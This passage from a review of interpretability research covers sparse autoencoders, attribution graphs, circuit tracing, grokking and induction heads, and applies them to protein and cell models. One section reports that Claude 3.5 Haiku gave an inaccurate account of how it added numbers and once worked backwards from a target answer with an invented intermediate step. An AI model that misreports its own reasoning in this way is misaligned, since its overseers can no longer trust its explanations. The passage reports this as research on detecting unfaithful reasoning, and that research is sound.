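Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, studied scGPT and scVI, another model of gene activity in single cells. To interpret a feature, they took a cell that activated it and found the most similar cells that did not. They then replaced the first cell's gene measurements with those of a similar cell, one gene at a time, and recorded how much the feature weakened. This shows which genes the feature depends on, whereas comparing cells that activate the feature with cells that don't would also pick up genes that merely vary with it.

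An immunologist then examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret, and some corresponded to a type of cell or to a process such as the release of chemical signals. But for nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor an automatic comparison with known biological pathways produced an interpretation.

### Are these the model's own units?

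An autoencoder always produces a set of features, whether or not the model uses them. One way to test the features is to train the autoencoder again from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for the language model Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Only 30% of the autoencoder's roughly 131,000 features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the units the model uses.

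The results also depend on how many features the autoencoder can learn. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for the word "bank" may split into features for investment banks and river banks in a larger autoencoder. In other cases, a specific feature absorbs a general one. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive for the word "short" because a feature for "short" already includes the information about its first letter.

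The loss causes this. Suppose the activations for "short" are (1, 1), where the first number stands for starting with S and the second for the word itself. With λ at 0.1, two separate features of strength 1 have a total penalty of 0.2. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is 0.14. Training therefore favours the combined feature. In biology, a general feature for membrane proteins could fail in the same way for a family of proteins that has its own feature.

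Part of the activations always remains unexplained. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to DINOv3, a model trained on everyday photographs. The features left out about 17% of the variation in the activations, and 21% on a different set of photographs. Claye and colleagues lost less than 5%, but even a small remainder can matter if it contains the subtle information researchers are looking for.

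An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features the autoencoders found were almost exclusively the most common ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the method can work very well when the data suit it.

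Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed random or nearly random.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people's concepts describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
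| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second test used automatic descriptions of the features. The random versions still learned something. In one, each direction could move up to 37° from its random starting point. But the differences were small, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

Features can look meaningful even when a model's weights are random. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heap and colleagues showed this for language models in 2025. Simon and Zou ran a similar check by shuffling ESM2's weights. Hundreds of features still responded to particular amino acids, which are present in the input, but none matched the more complex biological annotations, so the matches found in the trained model depended on what it had learned.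 The study of MAE-L and MAE-G made no such comparison, so some of its simpler features, such as cell density, might also appear in an untrained network.

### Making features more reliable

To examine why features differ between runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The average is much higher than the 30% for Llama 3 8B, but the models, autoencoder sizes and matching methods were different.

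The unstable features mattered less. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features were also less common and more often responded to fragments of words.

However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they were not just noise. Similarly, a position on a map can be described by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and south-east it is. Two autoencoders can find the same region but divide it differently, so the region may be a property of the model even when the individual features are not.

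The researchers then pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new autoencoder that started from them. It explained almost as much of the variation as an ordinary one and had more stable features. This is a practical improvement, but it could hinder discovery in biology, because rare features are more likely to be unstable and a pattern that nobody has noticed may well be rare.

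Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent splitting and absorption. They have to rebuild the activations using only their first few features, then using a larger group, and so on, which encourages the first features to stay general. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied this method to the version of ESM2 that ESMFold uses. In Beattie and colleagues' tests on photographs, the pictures that most activated a Matryoshka feature matched a single concept 81% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary features. But the Matryoshka autoencoder used only 6.5 features at a time, compared with 379 for the ordinary one, and left 59% of the variation unexplained.

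Developers can also change the model to suit the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers train a language model further so that its activations become sums of features at right angles to one another. Each activation then splits into features in only one way, which removes much of the ambiguity. But the features belong to the altered model, and the original may have worked differently.

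### Features without a name

When there are thousands of features and no names for most of them, researchers need a way to decide which ones to examine. Beattie and colleagues ranked features by how well they separated two groups of pictures:

selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the chance that a random picture from one group activates the feature more strongly than a random picture from the other. If P is 0.9, the selectivity is 0.8. The researchers tested this on butterfly subspecies that look alike because they mimic each other. The only labels were subspecies names, but the top features included markings that experts use to tell the subspecies apart. The experts already knew these markings, so the researchers could check the result. They leave the discovery of unknown markings to future work.

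Some features lack a name only because a database is incomplete. Swiss-Prot annotations covered fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found. One feature responded to a short pattern called a Nudix box, including in a protein where Swiss-Prot did not list one but another database confirmed it. Simon and Zou also had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, then use its descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the true values. Claude also had database information about the proteins, which probably helped, but many features without an annotation seem to have a meaning that can be described.

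Other features may match nothing that biologists have described. One major database of short functional patterns in proteins still had only about 350 entries in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) reports features that help predict the properties of proteins but have no known function. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of these features pointed to amino acids that nobody had previously connected with stability.

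Researchers can test whether such a feature is real without naming it, by checking whether it reappears in new autoencoders and whether it predicts experimental results. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. Proteins lost more function when a mutation switched off a feature at more positions. The study used features with known meanings, but the same test would work for an unnamed feature.

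Suppose a feature in a cell-image model passes tests like these. It appears in every run, and it is more active for proteins with a membrane-spanning helix than for proteins held at the same membrane by a fatty anchor. Erasing it makes the model worse at filling in hidden patches. But when biologists look at the pictures that activate it most, they cannot see what the pictures have in common.

The biologists could call it the helix feature, but that would only name something it helps to predict. Since the helix is too small to see, the feature may respond to a combination of brightness, texture and distance from the nucleus that people have no word for. The feature's weights define this combination exactly, but they are another long list of numbers. The biologists could replace the helix with a fatty anchor, photograph the cells again and see whether the feature weakens. They would know more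 about what affects the feature, but they might still be unable to say what it detects in the picture.

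## Mechanism: following a computation from input to answer

Even when researchers have listed a model's features and given each one a clear name, they still need to describe the mechanism to explain how the model reaches an answer. They usually do this by identifying a circuit, which is the part of the network, including its connections, that they claim carries out the steps from input to output.

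*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a complete account of a computation into the algorithm the model follows and where in the network each step happens. In the paper's example, a network recognises rectangles. Some units detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final unit checks that there are four right angles. The account also needs a rule for translating activations into steps, such as how active a unit must be to count as "right angle found". Running the network for one more step and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then working out the step by hand.

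A complete account would also specify which inputs it applies to and show that the rest of the network makes no difference. OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks comes close to this standard, but only because the researchers had trained the model with very few connections. Ordinary models have too many connections to follow one by one, so researchers usually trace the computation through a more readable substitute.

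### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model produces a single answer. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which other features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

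A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers that process the information at each word separately. The researchers replaced the second kind with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word.

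The researchers tested their best transcoder for a smaller research model on words that the model predicted correctly but without great confidence. The substitute chose the same word only half the time. To study a particular input, they therefore add back the transcoder's unexplained error at each layer and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The substitute then produces the same output as the original for that input, though it may still compute it differently.

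With attention held fixed, the contribution of one feature to another is a simple product:

contribution = a × w

Here a is the strength of the first feature and w is the weight of its connection to the second. Suppose two features have strengths of 2 and 3 and connect to a third with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. They contribute 1 and −0.6, so the third feature receives a total of 0.4. The third feature becomes active if that total is above its threshold. Each arrow in the graph represents one of these contributions.

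Even a short input can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They estimate each feature's influence on the answer by multiplying the shares along each path and adding the results. If feature A supplies 60% of the input to feature B, B supplies 50% of the input to the answer, and A also supplies 10% of the answer's input directly, then A's influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. Removing the least influential features typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of what it explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

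The graph describes the substitute, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. The researchers test these by intervening in the original. For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a separate step.

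Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly, by switching off features in the smaller research model and measuring the effect on later features. The correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well across many layers. Some agreement is guaranteed, because the researchers hold part of the model fixed during an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

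### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku can complete "36+59=" without writing out any working. Its attribution graph contains several parallel paths. On one, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for totals near 92. Another path deals only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for totals that end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together give the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision.

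The features in the middle of each path work like entries in an addition table. There is a mathematical reason for this extra step. Suppose a feature receives a contribution u from the first number and v from the second, and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then u₁ + v₄ and u₂ + v₃ are both positive. But

(u₁ + v₄) + (u₂ + v₃) = (u₁ + v₃) + (u₂ + v₄)

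so at least one of the totals on the right must be positive too. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A single step cannot recognise all the sums that equal 5 without including others, so the network needs something in between.

Addition is unusually easy to check because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They had mislabelled some features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had thought a feature for 6 + 9 was a feature for totals ending in 5.

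When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened while the approximate path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98. The first digit was still right, but the last was 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the paths are separate, but gives less support to any detailed account of how the digits combine.

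The same features also work outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model recognises that such a context calls for addition.

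### The method the model described

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced its answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. The description is partly right because the model does look up 6 + 9, but it uses the approximate path instead of carrying the 1.

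Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced correct totals. Because these abilities are separate, the model's explanation can closely match how people add without being accurate about the model.

Written reasoning that comes before an answer can be misleading too. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had worked backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate result that would lead to it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes tracing circuits for selected words in a model's written reasoning to detect where it differs from the model's internal computation.

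Models may still be able to report some of what happens inside them. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic, according to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. If so, a model's account of its reasoning could be accurate for some steps and unreliable for most others.

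### When the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in those cases they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Attention caused many of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph showed that the second "Sally" came from the first, but not why the model attended to that word. For multiple-choice questions, the graph showed the model copying the letter of the right option, but not how it had identified that option.

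The error terms can also hide the computation. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but the graph contained almost nothing but error terms for the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, although suppressing a feature can be an important step. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to know that these features would otherwise have been active.

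Other failures come from the features themselves. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split this function among many narrower features. A transcoder can also shorten a computation. In one comparison, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed seven successive steps of Copenhagen features, while the version that spans layers merged them into the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the original model goes through those steps.

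### Improvements since 2025

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where attention goes. An attention head gives each earlier word a score, and words with higher scores contribute more. The researchers split the score into pairs of features:

score = sum of qᵢ × kⱼ × mᵢⱼ over all pairs

where qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current word, kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier word, and mᵢⱼ is a fixed number that measures how strongly the head links them. Terms for errors and constants make up the rest of the score.

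For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded partly to a signal for any name and partly to a signal for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the second signal from "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts. For multiple-choice questions, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer. These results fill in much of what the first graphs missed. However, the method explains each word's score separately, so researchers still have to work out by hand why one word scored higher than the others. It also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, which makes the steps between attention layers harder to interpret.

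More researchers can now use these methods because several groups have rebuilt them for openly available models, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features, offers graphs with readable attention for one such model. Computing a graph takes a few seconds to a minute or two for models with up to 14 billion weights, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Understanding the graph takes much longer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features. The results are useful, but the study covered only 15 reference graphs from one model, and its method did not account for how the features influence one another.

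Researchers have also applied circuit tracing to models that work with images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes images and text, with human experts working out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders in a network that generates images, and finds that they reproduce its layers at least as well as sparse autoencoders do. These papers make it more plausible that the approach would work on a cell-image model, though neither studies one.

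In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) study the model directly instead of using a substitute. They split its weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights, and train this split so that each output needs as few parts as possible. The parts an output does not need must be removable in any combination, including those an automatic search picks to do the most damage.

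This test is stricter than removing all the unneeded parts at once. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so they appear unnecessary, but removing only one changes it. The stricter test therefore counts both as necessary. Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights, including its attention layers, and used what they learned to change how it predicts emoticons. The model is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large one.

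### How protein language models predict contacts

The most nearly explained mechanism in a biological model is how ESM2 predicts which amino acids touch in a folded protein. The explanation starts with co-evolution. If a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge may make the protein unstable, and a second that reverses the other can restore stability. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

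Suppose biologists compare 100 related proteins. At position 12, half have a positively charged amino acid and half a negatively charged one, and the same is true of position 47. If the positions were independent, about 25 proteins would have each of the four combinations. If instead the two positions have opposite charges in all 100 proteins, they probably touch.

Positions can also vary together indirectly, because A touches B and B touches C. Before protein language models, researchers dealt with this by fitting a statistical model to each family of related proteins. A common choice, the Markov random field, gives a sequence x the probability

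P(x) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ))

The term hᵢ measures how well an amino acid suits position i, and Jᵢⱼ measures how well two amino acids suit positions i and j together. The second sum runs over all pairs of positions. A large Jᵢⱼ suggests that the two positions are in direct contact. The formula describes only which amino acids tend to occur together and contains no physics.

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024), Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues investigated whether ESM2 does something similar. They changed one amino acid at a time and recorded how ESM2's predictions changed at every other position. For a protein of 100 amino acids, trying all 20 kinds at each position gives 2,000 sequences. ESM2 produces 2,000 scores for each sequence, one for each kind of amino acid at each position, so the result is a table of 4 million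 numbers. They then reduced the numbers for each pair of positions to a single one that measures how strongly the two positions affect each other.

The strongest pairs largely matched the amino acids that touch. The table therefore plays much the same role as J in the older models, but ESM2 can produce it from a single sequence, so its weights must already contain statistics about many protein families.

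The researchers then hid most of a protein's sequence to find out how much of it ESM2 needed to predict contacts. It recovered contacts best when they revealed continuous stretches around the two places that touch. They concluded that ESM2 stores pairs of motifs (short patterns of amino acids) that tend to occur together and touch. When it detects both motifs, it can predict the contact without computing how the whole protein folds.

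Isoforms are versions of a protein made from the same gene, and some lack a piece of the usual sequence. Structure predictors based on protein language models sometimes gave isoforms physically implausible shapes. These errors also suggest that the predictors rely on familiar motifs rather than simulating folding. A simulation should account for the possibility that a protein may not keep its shape after losing an important piece, but a system that relies on familiar motifs could easily fail to do so.

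This account is convincing about what kind of information ESM2 uses to predict contacts, but less complete as a mechanism. The experiments changed the input and observed the output, without identifying the weights that store a given pair of motifs or the steps by which ESM2 recognises one motif and finds its partner. Other computations could produce the same table. The results also concern ESM2, so they do not establish that newer models such as ESMC work the same way.

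Later work on structure predictors looked inside the network. For example, interventions by Lu and colleagues suggest that ESMFold first passes information from single amino acids to pairs, then uses the pairs to determine distances. The effect of steering electrical charge is harder to interpret. The network may have learned something about how charges attract, or it may have learned from known structures that opposite charges often face each other in hairpins. The experiments do not show which it learned, nor do they identify every step from a sequence to the position of each atom.

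### Many explanations for one small network

More detailed experiments might fill these gaps, but Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations can pass the usual tests even when researchers have complete access to a network and can try every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

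| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first looked for circuits by removing every possible combination of units and connections, and found 85 that gave the right answer on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of 536 per circuit.

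A single unit can have more than one interpretation because its activation is a number, and reading that number as true or false requires choosing a cut-off. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. If anything above 0.2 counts as true, the unit computes whether at least one input is 1. If the cut-off is 0.7, it computes whether both are. Either cut-off can be consistent with the rest of the circuit.

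The researchers also worked in reverse, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for places in the network where each could be. To test a match, they changed the activations that supposedly represented a step and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different units, which matters less than a disagreement about the algorithm. XOR has only four basic inputs, so it is an easy test for an explanation to pass. When the researchers trained networks on up to four logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, so a large model that learns many tasks might allow fewer explanations.

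Making the network larger had the opposite effect. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. It is unclear how these effects combine in a large language model, where nobody can list all the circuits.

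Several explanations can be equally simple, so choosing the simplest does not solve the problem. It would also be hard to justify rejecting a very different algorithm only because it uses one more unit.

An explanation may not have to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to let people predict and control a model. This standard works well when the purpose is clear and the tests cover the relevant inputs. But if two explanations make the same predictions for every tested protein and different predictions for an unfamiliar family, researchers would need to test proteins from that family.

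Another reply is that the tests are too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify leaving anything out. A circuit that gives the right answer on its own may not be what the complete network relies on. Braun and colleagues' test addresses part of this problem by requiring their explanation to work even when the unneeded parts are present in any combination. This should rule out some false explanations, though several may remain.

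### When almost any algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related problem with how researchers match algorithms to networks. One of its examples is the kind of task Makelov and colleagues studied in GPT-2, where the model has to name the person who receives something from another. A possible algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

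To test for this algorithm, researchers use activation patching to replace the activations thought to record the giver's position with those from another sentence. If the giver's position differs between the two sentences, the algorithm predicts that the model will switch its answer to the other name. The match is perfect if the model's output always agrees with the algorithm's prediction.

The activations that record the position may be spread over many units, so researchers first use a map φ to rearrange them:

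h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))

The map turns the activations h into a new list of the same length. Researchers replace some of its entries with those from the other sentence, then reverse the map to return to ordinary activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to choosing new axes, but the definition of a match does not require the map to be linear.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's values, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. Their proof mainly assumes that every input produces different activations at each layer, that each layer could lead to every possible output, and that the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the layers. Because the activations then identify the input, a sufficiently powerful map can itself carry out the computation that researchers attribute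 to the network. It can use the activations to find the value the algorithm needs, then choose new activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

The problem also occurs in practice. The researchers used small neural networks as the maps and tested them on new examples. Language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task. For the largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, a powerful map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

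The researchers failed to match every algorithm. In a different task, which involved comparing pairs of numbers, one algorithm never did much better than chance. They attribute this to a map that was not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

Limiting the maps to linear ones makes the test much more informative. In the largest language model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability. But this limit assumes that the model stores the relevant information along straight directions. There is good evidence that models store some information in other ways, which a linear test could miss. More powerful maps avoid this problem but make a match easier to achieve. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how powerful a map should be, a difficulty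 that also affects probes.

Researchers can reduce the risk of a spurious match by running the same test on an untrained network. For example, they might propose an algorithm for how a protein language model recognises membrane-spanning helices from the amino acid sequence. They could find the simplest map that matches the algorithm to the trained network, then fit the same kind of map to a copy with random weights. If only the trained network matched, that would be evidence that training produced something that fits the algorithm. They would also need to test other plausible algorithms, since more than one might fit equally well.

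## Learning route: how a capability forms during training

Different learning routes can lead to the same mechanism, as in the example of the closing quotation mark. Each training step overwrites the weights and leaves no record of the change, so researchers cannot work backwards from the finished model.

Training can also remove evidence of how a capability formed. Many networks learn with weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that only weights that help lower the error stay large. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, a weight that no longer helps falls to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000. A finished network may therefore contain almost no trace of a method it used for much of its training.

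Checkpoints preserve part of this history. Researchers can apply probes and interventions to each saved copy to find out when a feature or circuit appeared and what was there before it. They still have to infer what happened between checkpoints, and the order of two changes does not show that one caused the other.

### Memorising before adding

The best-understood learning route is how a small network learned to add on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used a clock with 113 numbers, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

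The network's internal workings show a different history from its test scores, which suggest that it learned nothing general for thousands of steps and then suddenly discovered addition. As described earlier, the finished network placed the numbers on circles. It used five circles, each with a different frequency, meaning how many times the numbers go round before returning to the start. There are 56 possible frequencies. Deleting any of the five from the network's output made its answers clearly worse, while deleting everything else improved them.

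Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to measure two kinds of error at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five circles contribute to its output, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when the five circles are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the circles.

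| Training steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Error on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falling | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rising | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Level | Drops suddenly |

The network memorised the training sums in the first period and built the general method in the second, while its test scores barely changed. In the third, weight decay removed the memorised answers.

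A hypothetical example shows why the scores can jump even when the network changes gradually. When the network is given a sum that was not in its training data, the general method favours the right answer, while what remains of its memorisation favours a wrong one.

| Training step | Lead the general method gives the right answer | Lead memorising gives a wrong answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
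| 2,000 | 1 | 7 | Wrong |
| 5,000 | 3 | 6 | Wrong |
| 8,000 | 5 | 5.5 | Wrong |
| 10,000 | 6 | 3 | Right |

Both influences change steadily, but the answer switches when one becomes stronger than the other. If this happens at about the same time for most unseen sums, accuracy rises sharply.

Restricted and excluded loss are progress measures, which are numbers calculated from a network's internal workings that change gradually as a mechanism forms. They can therefore reveal progress before test scores do. Nanda and colleagues could define these two measures only because they had already worked out the finished mechanism. Someone watching the same network during training would have had to guess that circles mattered, then find the right five frequencies among 3.8 million possible sets. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

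Some measurements can be made without knowing the mechanism. One is the sum of the squared weights, which fell slowly while the general method was forming and quickly during the cleanup. But this sum could fall during many kinds of change, so a drop does not show which method is replacing which.

The experiments partly explain why the network switched to the general method. That method needs smaller weights than a memorised list of answers, so weight decay favours it. With less weight decay, the jump came much later, and without weight decay or any similar rule, it did not come at all. With enough training sums, the delay disappeared and the errors on seen and unseen sums fell together. Barez and colleagues describe later work that treats grokking as a competition between the two methods. This account correctly predicted that a network could lose its general method, an effect the researchers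 called ungrokking.

Even here, researchers understand the learning route less well than the finished mechanism. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a similarly detailed explanation of the training process as an open problem. Progress measures divide training into stages, but they do not explain step by step why the weights formed circles. Language models also train on far more data, with far fewer passes through it, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking apply to them.

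### Induction heads

Language models also have a jump early in training. In the earlier example, a model can use an attention head called an induction head to repeat "Sally" after a second "Aunt". The induction head finds the word that followed the first "Aunt" and makes the model more likely to predict it again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which gives each word information about the word before it. This method works for any pair of words, including pairs in a random sequence that the model has never seen.

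Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how these heads form in 34 transformers. They wanted to know how much the models benefited from earlier text, an ability known as in-context learning. The measure they used is

score = L₅₀₀ − L₅₀

where L₅₀₀ is the average prediction error at the 500th token of a text and L₅₀ is the error at the 50th. A token is a word or part of a word, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 8% at the 50th position and 12% at the 500th, the errors are 2.53 and 2.12 and the score is about −0.4. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra text. Subtracting one error from the other removes most of the general skill that helps equally at both positions. The choice of 50 and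 500 was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions led to the same conclusions.

The in-context learning score improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed, while the overall error showed only a small bump. One-layer models, which normally cannot build this two-step circuit, had no such jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer could carry out both steps, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the circuit's formation caused the improvement in small models. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational.

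*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examined the jump more closely in a two-layer network. Each input contained two labelled handwritten characters, followed by another picture of one of them. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network could not memorise them and had to copy the label from the matching picture. For a while, it merely chose between the two labels in the input and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

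Several heads in the second layer had become induction heads, and their contributions added up. The strongest head reached about 98% accuracy on its own, and so did the others together without it. The researchers also held selected activations at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learned. This led them to identify three parts of the circuit that each developed smoothly and whose interaction could produce the jump. One part copies the label to the output, while earlier research had concentrated on how the network finds the matching item.

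A capability could improve suddenly even if its parts improve smoothly. Suppose success requires three steps, and x, y and z measure how well each works, so overall success is x × y × z. If all three improve from 0.1 to 0.3, success rises only from 0.001 to 0.027. If they improve from 0.7 to 0.9, it rises from 0.34 to 0.73. Training also rewards each step in proportion to how well the others work, because success grows with x at a rate of y × z. That rate is 0.01 when y and z are both 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. Progress is therefore slow until all three steps work at least partly.

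### Can the scoring rule create a jump?

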